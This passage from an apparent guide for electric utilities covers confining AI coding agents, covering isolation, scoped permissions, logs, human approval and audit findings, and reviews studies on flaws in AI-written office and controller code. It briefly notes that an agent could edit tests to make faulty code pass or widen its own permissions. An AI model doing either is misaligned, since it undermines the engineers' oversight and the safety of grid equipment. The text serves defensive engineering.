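It is also debatable whether writing Tool C, the capacitor controller, counts as a low-risk task. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, drafting the program in an isolated environment is low-risk, because the draft controls no equipment and the utility can delete it, but loading the program into the PLC is not. A utility can therefore reasonably let an agent write Tool C but should never let it install the program. The task must also be non-sensitive, which depends on the data the agent receives.

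### An isolated environment with invented data

The agent should work in a development environment that has no route to OT. A virtual machine on an engineer's laptop may not be enough, because it often shares the laptop's network connection, including any VPN. A server on its own network segment is safer. Its firewall should allow connections only to the code repository, an internal store of approved packages and, if the model runs elsewhere, the model's service. Staff can check these limits by using the agent's account to try to reach OT and other blocked systems from inside the environment.

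The utility also has to keep protected grid information (BCSI) out of the environment. A cloud-based agent may send hundreds of requests a day, too many for anyone to review before they are sent. A more practical approach is to check data before it enters the environment and treat everything inside as already disclosed to the AI company.

Developers can give an AI tool scrubbed real data or invented data. A scrubbing script replaces substation names, network addresses and usernames, but the remaining details may still identify the site. If only one substation in the region has five 230 kV lines and a 60 MVAR capacitor bank, anyone with a public map might recognise it under a false name. The script can also miss names in old code comments and document properties.

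Invented data are safer to give an agent than real data, because a fictional network with three substations and a dozen breakers reveals nothing about the actual grid. It can also include awkward cases, such as a missing timestamp, a breaker partway between open and closed, or the hour that repeats when the clocks go back. But it contains only the problems someone thought of, so staff still have to run the finished tool on real data, on a computer the agent can't reach.

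### Identities and permissions

Each agent needs its own account. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent a separate cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates, and denying access to any agent missing from a central register. If an agent uses an engineer's account, the utility can't cut off the agent without locking out the engineer.

Tom Alrich argues in Energy Central that NERC should never rewrite CIP-004 to treat agents like people who have passed a background check and had training. This position is sensible, and a named employee should remain responsible for whatever an agent does, even when the agent has its own account.

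The agent's account should start with no permissions, and its owner should add only those the task needs. Access should expire when the job ends, so that a stolen key works for at most an eight-hour shift, for example, rather than up to a year. Short-lived keys do little to limit the agent's own mistakes, though, because it can delete a database in seconds. Denying the account permission to delete anything important matters more for those.

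The system should check permissions on every request, because an attacker can exploit a stored approval. The agent must not be able to change its own permissions, or it could remove all the other limits.

### Packages, logs and the way out

An agent that needs a package should get it from the internal store, which holds only versions that staff have checked. Attackers publish malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones. Models also sometimes invent package names, and an attacker who has registered one of those names can get code onto the computer of anyone who installs the package. If the store lacks a package, the agent can file a request for a person to review.

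The same applies to add-ons that let an agent search a database or use another program. The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions. They also want each tool to have a plain, standard description, because agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

The logs should record the agent's prompts, the files it read, the commands it ran, the packages it installed and the connections it tried to make. The agent should not be able to alter the logs, and a person should have to approve any request to delete one. The agencies acknowledge that such logs can be huge and repetitive. A small utility could set alerts for a few events that should be rare, such as a blocked connection or an attempt to read a file outside the project. If BCSI gets into a prompt, the log will contain a copy, so the log needs protection too.

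Finally, a person approves anything that leaves the environment, such as code for release, exported files or connections to new addresses. The agencies list outgoing network connections among the actions that need human review where an error would have serious consequences.

Too many approvals can make review useless, because someone who has to approve forty routine commands a day will soon stop reading them. It is better to let the agent work freely in an environment that contains nothing valuable and to require one careful approval before anything leaves it. That works only if the environment really is isolated, so isolation comes first.

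### Cloud, private cloud or on site

The utility also has to choose where the model runs. In a cloud service, many customers share the AI company's systems. A private cloud instance reserves capacity for one customer in a provider's data centre. An on-site model runs on the utility's own servers.

| | Cloud service | Private cloud instance | On-site model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts go | The AI company's shared systems | An area reserved for the utility | The utility's servers |
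| Who outside the utility might see them | AI company staff, as the contract allows | Cloud provider staff, under tighter limits | Nobody, if the utility secures the servers |
| Work for the utility | Checking terms on storage and training | Also configuring access, logging and location | Buying, securing and updating everything |
| Quality of the model | Usually the best | Often the same | Usually somewhat weaker |
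| Use with BCSI | Avoid | Only after a compliance review | Possible, with the usual access controls |

Encryption helps less with AI coding tools than with cloud storage. A utility can encrypt a stored file and keep the only key, so the provider cannot read it. But a model ordinarily needs readable text, so the provider's systems have to handle the contents unencrypted at some point.

Energy Central reports that NERC auditors have already been identifying potential violations involving cloud services, and one case in FERC's 2025 audit report concerned a company that used an online service for its badge system. With either a badge system or a coding tool, the utility has to show who could access what, and the provider holds part of the evidence, although only the badge system guards protected equipment directly.

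Running the model on site means the utility doesn't have to send its data to an outside provider, but the agent can still misuse a password, install a bad package or send a command to a controller. An on-site agent with administrator rights on an engineering workstation is more dangerous than a cloud agent in an isolated environment with invented data. For most utilities, especially small ones, the isolated cloud agent is the better default. An on-site model makes sense when a task can't be done without BCSI and the utility has the staff to maintain the servers.

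### What FERC's auditors found in 2026

The October 2026 audit report by FERC staff discusses "super intelligence" tools in networks covered by the CIP standards. Its examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber. Staff linked the access these tools provide to three requirements of CIP-004-7: R4 on authorising access, R5 on revoking it and R6 on access to BCSI. They also set out considerations for applying CIP-005, CIP-007, CIP-011 and CIP-013.

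A utility may get a general office AI assistant without deciding to. Ampyx Cyber notes that vendors add AI features to software already in use, often without a request from anyone at the utility. An assistant that searches every document its user can open makes old mistakes in file permissions more serious. If a folder of relay settings has been open to the whole company for years, a casual question may now bring up its contents.

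To meet the three CIP-004 requirements, a utility should be able to show who authorised each tool's access, whether the tool can open BCSI, and how to revoke its access when the tool's user leaves. Ampyx Cyber suggests keeping records of permissions before and after each change, test results showing what the tool can reach, and a list of the destinations it may contact. Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* describes how FERC's auditors also interview staff and observe systems in operation, so written policies alone may not satisfy them.

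The audits covered only several companies, so the finding shows that AI tools have reached protected networks but not how common this is.

### The permissions of an agent that builds Tool B

The agent that builds Tool B needs to know the format of the SCADA exports and the rules for ordering switching steps, but it doesn't need to know anything about the real grid. Its permissions could look like this:

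| Resource | Agent's access |
|---|---|
| Tool B's project folder | Read and write |
| Code repository | Submit changes for review, but not approve or release them |
| Invented network and exports | Read only |
| Switching rules and acceptance tests written by engineers | Read only |
| Internal package store | Install approved versions |
| Model's service | The only connection allowed outside the utility |
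| Real exports, network diagrams and past switching orders | None |
| SCADA, the staging server and jump hosts | None, and no network route |
| Email and web browsing | None |
| Activity logs | None; the environment writes them |

Giving the agent read-only access to the tests stops it from changing them to make a faulty program pass. Blocking its access to email and the web removes the easiest ways for an attacker to feed it instructions. The agent then can't look up documentation online, so an engineer has to put copies in the project folder.

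An engineer might start a job at the beginning of the working day. The environment issues an eight-hour key to the agent's account and records the engineer as responsible. The agent writes the code that reads the exports and runs the tests. When it asks for a package that handles time zones, a colleague of the engineer checks the package and adds it to the store. At the end of the day, the engineer reviews the changes and decides whether to accept them, and the key expires. A separate account, which no agent can use, later builds the version for release.

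An agent writing Tool C could have much the same permissions, plus a simulated controller to run the program on. It should not have access to the software that loads programs into real PLCs.

People are most tempted to bypass these limits when something breaks. Suppose Tool B crashes on a real export two weeks after its release, with a storm approaching. The quickest way to fix it is to give the agent the whole file, which may describe part of a protected network. Even the error message may contain device names.

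The engineer should instead find the record that caused the crash. If it shows a breaker in mid-travel with no timestamp, the engineer can create a record with the same combination for a fictional breaker and give that to the agent. This might take half an hour, during which operators write their switching instructions by hand. The engineer can keep the fictional record in the test data so that later versions of Tool B are tested on it too.

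## Checking AI-written administrative software

Restricting a coding agent protects the utility while the agent works, but it doesn't improve the code. A well-isolated agent can still write an outage report that leaks customer data or miscounts interruptions, so someone has to check Tool A before people rely on it.

In studies from 2026, the share of AI-written work with a security weakness ranged from about 3% to more than 60%, mainly because the studies measured different things.

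### Laboratory tests

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has run much the same test on AI models several times. It gives them 80 programming tasks that they can solve securely or insecurely, without mentioning security. In the first round, models produced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% by July 2026, almost unchanged from 55% in the first round.

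That average covers more than 100 models, old and new, so even a large improvement in the latest ones would raise it slowly. The latest models aren't much better on this test, though. Of the 11 in the summer 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%.

The results vary more by type of flaw than by model. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another person's browser. If Tool A shows ticket comments on a web page, cross-site scripting is the more likely problem.

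Veracode tested models without the tools that let an agent run and revise its code. Veracode's announcement gives no figure for human programmers, and the company profits when customers worry about insecure code.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, notes that many well-known coding benchmarks score only whether a program works. Wu, Ge and colleagues scored function and security together in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026). They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had agents rewrite it from a specification that never mentioned security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, ranging from rewriting a single function to rewriting a large part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

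The six agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the best of them, running Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1%.

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of AI-written office programs are insecure, because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases in which security mattered. They also did not give the tasks to human programmers, though each task came from a flaw in a real project, so in a sense the original developers had already failed it.

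The pattern of failures is more useful to a utility than the headline figure. Agents did best on memory safety (34.3%), where the defence is part of writing careful code. They almost never succeeded when the defence was an unstated policy, such as which data to withhold (0.7%) or which network addresses to refuse (2.4%).

Agents also copy security flaws from existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of existing code elsewhere in the project. On 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when similar code nearby was insecure. On 96 tasks to build a new web application, the drop was only 3.4 points when neighbouring applications were insecure, compared with having no neighbours. The C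 and C++ tests included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The study did not test people, who also copy old code, but a utility that has an agent build Tool A on top of a ten-year-old reporting script should expect some of the script's flaws to reappear.

The closest match to Tool A is a study of office automation scripts, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026). Kahn and Hastings gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, and every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities. Nine of the 17 kinds of flaw appeared in code from all three, so changing vendors would not have helped much. However, another model, Claude Code, identified the flaws, and a reviewer told to look for vulnerabilities may well count minor ones. The scripts also all came from models, so the study can't show whether an employee would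 have written safer ones.

### Code in real projects

Studies of public software projects are more reassuring. Several compare AI-written and human-written code. The studies mostly examine pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) collected 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, of which people wrote 4,027 and AI agents wrote the rest. In the subset suitable for scanning, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained a suspicious security pattern, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as the others. Maintainers later reversed 6.1% of the accepted changes from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those from the agent Devin, and 11.5% of those from people.

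*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. These results are only partly independent support for Kraishan, since both studies drew on the same public dataset.

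*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares code whose comments credit an AI tool with matched, older human-written code from the same projects. A scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human-written code. The rates of high-risk alerts were about equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. But the files with AI-written code needed more follow-up changes over the next 90 days, so some of the effort may have moved from writing to maintenance.

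That maintenance doesn't always happen. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 changes credited to AI tools and found that 9.1% introduced at least one problem. Most of the problems only made the code harder to maintain, but the changes introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Of the problems tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Liu and colleagues did not measure human-written changes in the same way.

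Older results mostly describe outdated models. The often-cited finding by Pearce and colleagues that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's code in security-sensitive situations was vulnerable dates from 2021. In a much larger study, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, but most of the models they used are now several generations old. A scanner flagged 5.55% of the human-written Python functions and 5.72% to 8.02% of the AI-written ones. The gap was wider in Java, while in C the human-written code had more of the severe findings. A small later test suggests that the problem persists. Claude Opus 4.8 produced code with security findings on about a third of 600 tasks, although Improta and colleagues had picked those tasks because they tended to cause problems.

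The laboratory and field results can both be right, because developers in real projects choose which tasks to give an agent and can correct or discard bad code before it becomes part of the project. The field studies also relied on scanners, which miss many flaws, so the absolute flaw rates they report are too low. The comparison with human-written code is less affected, provided the scanners miss about the same share of flaws in both kinds of code.

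Tool A falls between the two settings. Compiling a report is easier than the tasks Wu and colleagues chose, but an outage coordinator who can't read code can't screen it the way an experienced maintainer does. A utility therefore can't assume that Tool A is as good as code in a popular public project unless someone with skills like the maintainer's reviews it.

### The British position

On March 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post on vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI model and accepting the result with little inspection. Cyber Tzar (2026) lists the post as *Vibe check: AI may replace SaaS (but not for a while)*, where SaaS is software that customers rent as an online service. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC considers vibe coding an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at present, but also sees in it "glimpses of a new paradigm".

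The optimism in this position rests on the poor record of human programmers. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described manually produced software as "consistently vulnerable" and called the chance to disrupt it "a huge opportunity". According to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*, the agency's research shows that defects per line have stayed roughly constant while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months on average, so the number of defects must double too. AI could lower the defect rate, but if it halves the rate and leads people to write four times as much code, the total number of defects still doubles.

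The two halves are compatible because they apply to different people and different times. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects large productivity gains for experienced developers, but the outage coordinator is not an experienced developer. The Record links the NCSC's comments to investors' fear that companies will build their own tools and stop renting software. A utility that builds its own tools has more programs to patch itself.

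The risk is probably tolerable for Tool A because the tool controls nothing and the utility can limit the data it can access, but the utility still has to do the checks.

### The checks and what they miss

Checking starts with written requirements, before any code exists. Wu and colleagues gave models one extra sentence with every task, asking for a secure program without plausible vulnerabilities. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by more than 15 points for two other models, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that security instructions lowered the average rate of vulnerable code by only 4 points. Adding such a sentence takes almost no effort, but a utility should not depend on it.

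The reminder barely helped agents decide which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse. A model can't infer those policies from the code, so people have to write them down. For Tool A, the requirements might be that the report contains no customer names, that the program connects only to the ticket database, and that it rejects a ticket whose repair time comes before its outage time. Requirements can't cover situations nobody thought of, and an agent might not follow them.

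Next, someone who did not prompt the AI should review the code. The person who prompted it knows what the program is supposed to do and tends to assume the code does it. A fresh reviewer is more likely to ask what happens when a field is empty, or who can put text into it. For Tool A, the reviewer could be a programmer from another department, who may not know which interruptions the regulator counts, so the coordinator should explain the rules and work through a few cases. Even a good reviewer gets tired reading a long program and misses things.

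Static analysis scanners examine code without running it and are good at finding known patterns, such as a database query assembled from a user's text. Liu and colleagues describe a case where Copilot wrote such a query in a Microsoft project, and it remained there for several weeks. Their manual check suggests that roughly one in seven of the scanners' findings was a false alarm.

Missed flaws are the larger problem. *Broken by Default* proved each flaw was real by using a mathematical solver to find an input that triggers it. Six industry scanners together missed 97.8% of these flaws. That figure depends on the kinds of flaw a solver can prove, so it may not hold for an office program, but a clean scan is still weak evidence that a program is free of flaws.

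Dependency scanning compares a program's libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities. It can't detect unreported flaws, and it may not recognise code that the agent copied from a library into the program. Secret scanning looks for passwords and access keys in the code. Kraishan found possible hard-coded credentials less often in agents' pull requests (0.9%) than in people's (2.2%), but one leaked database password would be enough to cause trouble.

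Both scans should cover the finished package as well as the source code. *VibeGuard* (2026) discusses a leak from Claude Code that came entirely from the packaging settings. Tool A could leak data the same way if the agent packages a folder of real trouble tickets left over from testing.

Someone other than the agent that wrote the code needs to write the tests, because the agent's own tests can repeat its misunderstanding. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a function that imports files and also wrote 33 checks for it. The function passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but failed all four security tests. An attacker could exploit the way the function read data by uploading a file.

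The best independent tests of Tool A are reports that the utility has already filed. The coordinator runs the tool on last year's tickets and investigates every difference from the filed figures. Suppose 400 customers lose power at 9 p.m. and a crew restores it at midnight, but the ticket has no restoration time. If the code treats the missing time as equal to the start time, the outage adds nothing to the total, when it should add 400 × 180 = 72,000 customer-minutes. The comparison would expose this error unless whoever prepared last year's figures had made the same one, and old tickets can't test a case that has never occurred.

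Fuzzing covers some of those cases. A fuzzer feeds a program thousands of random or damaged inputs and checks for crashes, which suits the part of Tool A that reads imported tickets. A wrong total doesn't cause a crash, so the tester should also give the fuzzer rules that must always hold. For example, no outage can have a negative length, and the regional totals must add up to the company total. The company total can satisfy these rules and still be wrong.

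### When code arrives faster than people can read it

In organisations that use AI coding tools, AI now writes about half of the code developers add, according to Veracode. The number of reviewers has not risen to match, and Kraishan concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews. Claude Code's pull requests typically waited 12.6 hours for a first review, probably because they were so long, compared with one to four hours for the other agents.

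A utility has fewer reviewers than a popular public project. If Tool A has 1,800 lines and a careful reviewer reads 200 an hour, one review takes nine hours. The coordinator can ask the agent for a new version the same afternoon, and if the agent rewrites most of the file, the reviewer has to start again.

The simplest response is to accept code only as fast as people can review it. The coordinator can tell the agent to make small changes and leave the rest of the code alone, and the reviewer can reject a 1,000-line change if the task was to fix a column heading. Reading the riskiest parts first also helps. In Tool A, these are the parts that handle text from outside, open network connections, use passwords or calculate the filed totals. Code that only sets chart colours needs much less review.

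AI reviewers can do some of the code review. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code the agents had just written, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. In *Broken by Default*, models recognised 70 of their own 89 proven flaws, or 78.7%. Evidently a model can often spot its own mistakes, so a separate review step is worthwhile even with the same model.

The AI reviewers still missed between a fifth and a third of the flaws. Both experiments started with code that the researchers knew to be vulnerable, so the detection rates don't show how often an AI reviewer raises false alarms about sound code. False alarms matter because a reviewer that flagged everything would catch every flaw but be useless to a busy engineer.

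A model from another company may be a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code. In Wu and colleagues' tests, at least one of the six models produced working and secure code on 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model, so the models fail on partly different tasks. However, the tests measured writing code, and the results may not apply to reviewing it. No model succeeded on the other 56% of tasks, which is a good reason to keep a person in the process and to assume that some flaws will get through.

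### Limiting what a flaw can reach

The utility can run Tool A so that a flaw does little harm even if every check misses it. A common way is to use a container, which runs a program in its own part of a computer, with its own files and permissions. Containers don't restrict much by default, so an administrator has to set the limits.

Tool A should run under an account that has no administrator rights and can write only to the folder for finished reports. A firewall outside the container should block traffic to all destinations except those on a fixed list, and Tool A must not be able to change that list. Limits on memory and running time keep a runaway report from slowing down other programs on the same server.

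The database should have its own limits on Tool A's access. Tool A's account should be able to read tickets but not change or delete them, and only the columns that the report uses should be readable. If the report uses only outage times and customer counts, the account should not have access to names and phone numbers.

These limits are particularly valuable because they address the weaknesses that agents handled worst in Wu and colleagues' tests. A fixed list of destinations blocks unknown addresses even if the code doesn't, and a program can't reveal a phone number it never received. The limits also make it harder for Tool A to gain new powers unnoticed. For example, a new function that corrects times in the outage management system will fail until an administrator grants write access, and the request for access gives the utility a chance to reclassify the tool.

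Containers share the core of the host computer's operating system, and a flaw there can let a program escape. A separate virtual machine gives stronger isolation but takes more work to maintain. Data can still leave either one through a permitted route, such as the report itself. Isolation also doesn't prevent or detect wrong totals, so the utility still has to compare Tool A's results with reports it has already filed.

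### One flaw in Tool A

Suppose the coordinator wants the report to include photos of storm damage. When customers report an outage online, they can add a photo's web address, which goes into the trouble ticket. The agent writes a function that downloads whatever is at that address and attaches it to the report. The function works correctly on ordinary tickets.

An attacker then reports an outage and gives the address of a page on the utility's internal network, such as a list of employees' phone numbers. The attacker can't open that page from outside, but the server running Tool A can. Security engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery. In Wu and colleagues' tests of it, the success rate for refusing addresses was 2.4%.

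| Check | Would it find the flaw? |
|---|---|
| Written requirements | Only if they state where photos may come from |
| Review by another person | Probably, if the reviewer asks who can fill in the address |
| Static analysis | Perhaps, but a scanner may lose track of the address once it has passed through the database |
| Dependency and secret scanning | No, because the libraries are sound and the code contains no password |
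| Independent tests | Only if one of the test tickets has an address that the tool should refuse |
| Fuzzing | Unlikely, because random addresses simply fail to load |

The best chance of catching this flaw is a reviewer who notices that a stranger can choose the address Tool A gets photos from. A few lines of code can fix it by making Tool A accept photos only from the utility's own upload server and refuse redirects to other addresses. The engineer should also add a ticket with a forbidden address to the tests, so that they fail if a later rewrite removes the protection.

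If every check misses the flaw and Tool A runs without containment, it downloads the phone list and attaches it to the report. If the utility publishes its reports, the attacker can read the list online. The separation between the business and control networks should keep Tool A from reaching a breaker this way, but many other internal pages could leak.

If Tool A runs in a container that can connect only to the ticket database and the upload server, the download fails. The report is missing one photo, and the firewall records that Tool A tried to open an internal page. The attacker could still cause a small leak by giving the address of another customer's photo on the upload server. But Tool A has no ordinary reason to contact anything other than those two systems, so a single blocked connection should be enough for the utility to stop the tool and look for the flaw.

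## Testing and proving AI-written controller programs

The checks for Tool A mostly examine the code or compare a finished report with a known answer. Tool C, the capacitor controller, needs those checks too, but it also runs many times a second, keeps data from one run to the next, and changes the voltage it measures. Every line of such a program can look right, and the program can still do the wrong thing over several minutes. The utility therefore has to test how it behaves over time, including when equipment responds late or not at all.

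### Scan cycles, languages and interlocks

A PLC repeats a routine called the scan cycle. It copies its sensor readings into memory, runs the program from top to bottom on that copy, and sends the results to its outputs. It then handles communications and resets a watchdog, a timer that trips if a scan takes too long. A cycle typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds, according to *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026).

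The order of statements matters within a scan. If the program sets a command twice, only the second value reaches the equipment. If a breaker moves halfway through a scan, the program doesn't read its new position until the next scan.

The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines five programming languages for industrial controllers. Ladder diagram resembles the wiring of old relay panels, with contacts and coils on horizontal rungs. Function block diagram connects ready-made blocks with lines, and sequential function chart lays out a process in steps. Structured Text looks like ordinary code. The fifth language, instruction list, is obsolete. Ladder diagram accounts for over 60% of installed programs in North American and Japanese manufacturing, but most research on AI-written controllers uses Structured Text. A utility whose technicians read only ladder diagrams could end up with a program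 they can't check.

An interlock is logic that blocks a command unless some condition holds. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemical reactor that may receive acid only while it is between 20% and 90% full. Tool C needs at least two interlocks: one to stop it from reconnecting the capacitor bank before the stored charge has drained, and one to stop it from telling the breaker to open and close at the same time.

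### Programs that compile and still fail

A compiler checks that a program follows the rules of the language, but not that it behaves correctly. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 Structured Text tasks, running each program beside a reference program and comparing every output after every scan. Across direct prompting and three more elaborate methods, 83.99% of the programs compiled, but only 72.07% matched the reference throughout.

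One failure involved a shift register, which passes values along a row of four bits. GPT-4o's program moved the first bit first instead of the last, so each later move copied a bit that the previous move had just overwritten, and the new value spread through all four bits in a single scan. Two scans later a reset cleared the register and its outputs matched the correct program's again, so a test that checked only the final output would have missed the error.

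Of 157 wrong programs that five of the models wrote by direct prompting, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. Even a wrong output that lasts one scan may start a breaker moving, so testers of Tool C should record every scan.

The most common errors were incorrect output updates (27.4%), arithmetic or boundary mistakes (22.3%), and mistakes in timing or calling order (15.9%). With direct prompting, models succeeded on 87.17% of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but on only 48.61% of those with more than 80. Chen and colleagues raised the overall rate from 74.63% to 83.31% by having the model write tests first, then five programs, and keeping the program that did best. A utility could do the same cheaply, but it would still need tests that the model did not write.

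### PLCWorld

Even a program that issues the right commands in the right order can fail, because issuing a command doesn't guarantee that the equipment has carried it out. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that must hold a part before a lift raises it. The program closes the gripper, waits a fixed time and starts the lift. If the gripper is slow, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the part.

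Tool C could make the same mistake. Suppose it starts a five-minute discharge timer when it tells the breaker to open, but the breaker sticks for four minutes. When the timer runs out, the bank has been discharging for only one minute and may not be safe to reconnect. The timer should start when the position contact shows that the breaker has opened.

To find such faults, Kim and colleagues connected Structured Text programs to simulated machines. After each scan, the program's outputs move the simulated devices, and the devices' new state determines the next sensor readings. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, half about positioning machinery and half about handling materials. Each task runs under several conditions, such as different starting positions or device speeds, for 473 cases in all. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks involve several functions of one job, and hard tasks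 involve independent jobs that share equipment or space.

The tasks draw on control patterns from 2,201 industrial project files and related documents. Four practitioners reviewed every task, and Kim and colleagues revised 18 in response. Reference programs completed all 473 cases without breaking a safety rule, so the tasks are solvable.

Six models wrote three programs for each task. The table's success columns average the two kinds of task, weighted by number of cases. The violation column covers only programs that ran. The last column gives the share of accepted cases, across all difficulty levels, in which the program failed the task, broke a safety rule, or both.

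| Model | Success: easy | Success: medium | Success: hard | Safety violations on hard cases (positioning / handling) | Accepted but failed or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 84.1% | 24.5% | 65.1% / 32.2% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 82.6% | 13.7% | 75.0% / 32.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 68.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% / 54.8% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 71.7% | 3.1% | 72.5% / 53.1% | 49.5% |
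| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 50.8% | 1.2% | 50.0% / 61.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 37.5% / 57.1% | 87.7% |

GPT-5.5's score fell from 83.96% on easy cases to 24.51% on hard ones. The share of cases in which it broke a safety rule rose even more steeply, from 1.67% of easy cases to 7.05% of medium cases and 65.12% of hard cases on positioning tasks. On handling tasks, the rates were 0%, 1.77% and 32.24%.

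A program can complete its task but break a safety rule along the way, as happened in 16 of GPT-5.5's 889 successful cases. Doubling the time allowed raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by only 1.34 percentage points, so most failures weren't just due to slowness.

"Accepted" is a low standard, because the check covered only whether a program had the permitted form and used the right inputs and outputs. Requiring programs to pass a widely used industrial compiler is stricter, but it didn't help much. In one of the workflows, 94 of the 100 final programs passed the compiler, yet 179 of the 452 cases for those 94 (39.6%) ended in a failed task, a safety violation or both.

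#### Workflows that check their own code

Kim and colleagues also tested four workflows, all using GPT-5.5, that generate a program and then check and repair it. The best known, *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), divides the work among AI agents that plan, write, debug and formally verify the code. LLM4PLC likewise uses a compiler and a formal checker. AutoPLC looks up examples for a particular vendor's equipment and repairs compiler errors, while SemaPLC also runs the program and observes its outputs.

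None of the four workflows was clearly better than asking GPT-5.5 once. The single request succeeded in 61.1% of cases, compared with 63.0% for AutoPLC, 57.9% for LLM4PLC, 55.4% for SemaPLC and 52.9% for Agents4PLC. The results are too uncertain to establish any of these differences. Kim and colleagues had to adapt each workflow and limit its time and computing resources, so the original versions might do better.

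Formal verification often timed out. With Agents4PLC, it reached its two-minute limit on 69 of the 100 tasks. The programs for the 11 tasks that passed verification succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without a safety violation, although those tasks may have been easier.

#### The sensor that both the code and the proof misread

The three failures among those 40 cases all came from one program, which was supposed to release a part onto a receiver. One sensor signal meant that the receiver had received the part, but the program treated it as meaning that the receiver was ready. The program therefore waited for that signal before releasing the part, but the signal could come only after the release. In all three conditions, the gripper held the part until the simulation ended.

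The program passed the formal check because the workflow had also generated the properties to be checked, and they contained the same misreading. They required the receipt signal to be on before the gripper opened, and the program met that requirement. The checker also had no model of the machine and let every input take any value at any time, so the proof did not show that the signal could never arrive.

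The equivalent for Tool C would be to treat the signal "bank connected" as "bank ready to connect". The controller would then never connect the bank, and a proof based on the same reading would confirm that this was correct. An engineer should therefore write the properties from the wiring drawings, without looking at the code or asking the model that wrote it what the signals mean.

#### How far PLCWorld applies to Tool C

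PLCWorld's machines simulate factory equipment, and nobody has validated them against measurements from real equipment. None of the tasks involves a breaker, a transformer or a capacitor bank. In the main comparison, each of the six models answered in a single turn, without tools or the ability to run its code, whereas a coding agent would normally test and revise its work. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The hard tasks also had far more signals than the easy ones, so shared equipment may not explain the whole drop in performance.

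The absolute rates are therefore a poor forecast for Tool C, which most resembles an easy case because it has one basic function and perhaps a dozen signals. The sharp drop when independent jobs share equipment is the finding most likely to apply to Tool C. If the utility asks the agent to extend Tool C to coordinate three banks on the same busbar, the utility should treat the result as a new and harder program.

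### What the other evaluations measured

Koziolek and colleagues, who work at the automation company ABB, report much higher figures. Their tool, Spec2Control, turns a control narrative, a prose description of how a plant should operate, into function block diagrams. On 10 narratives with 65 sections, GPT-5 chose the right control strategy every time and correctly made 98.6% of the main connections and set 168 of 173 alarm values (97.1%).

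These percentages measure how closely the diagrams match expert-reviewed ones. Koziolek and colleagues left out the "glue logic", such as the Boolean expressions that form interlocks, because there are many valid ways to write it. They also did not score the diagrams by running them. In the five alarm errors, the model either invented a value or missed one that was in the text.

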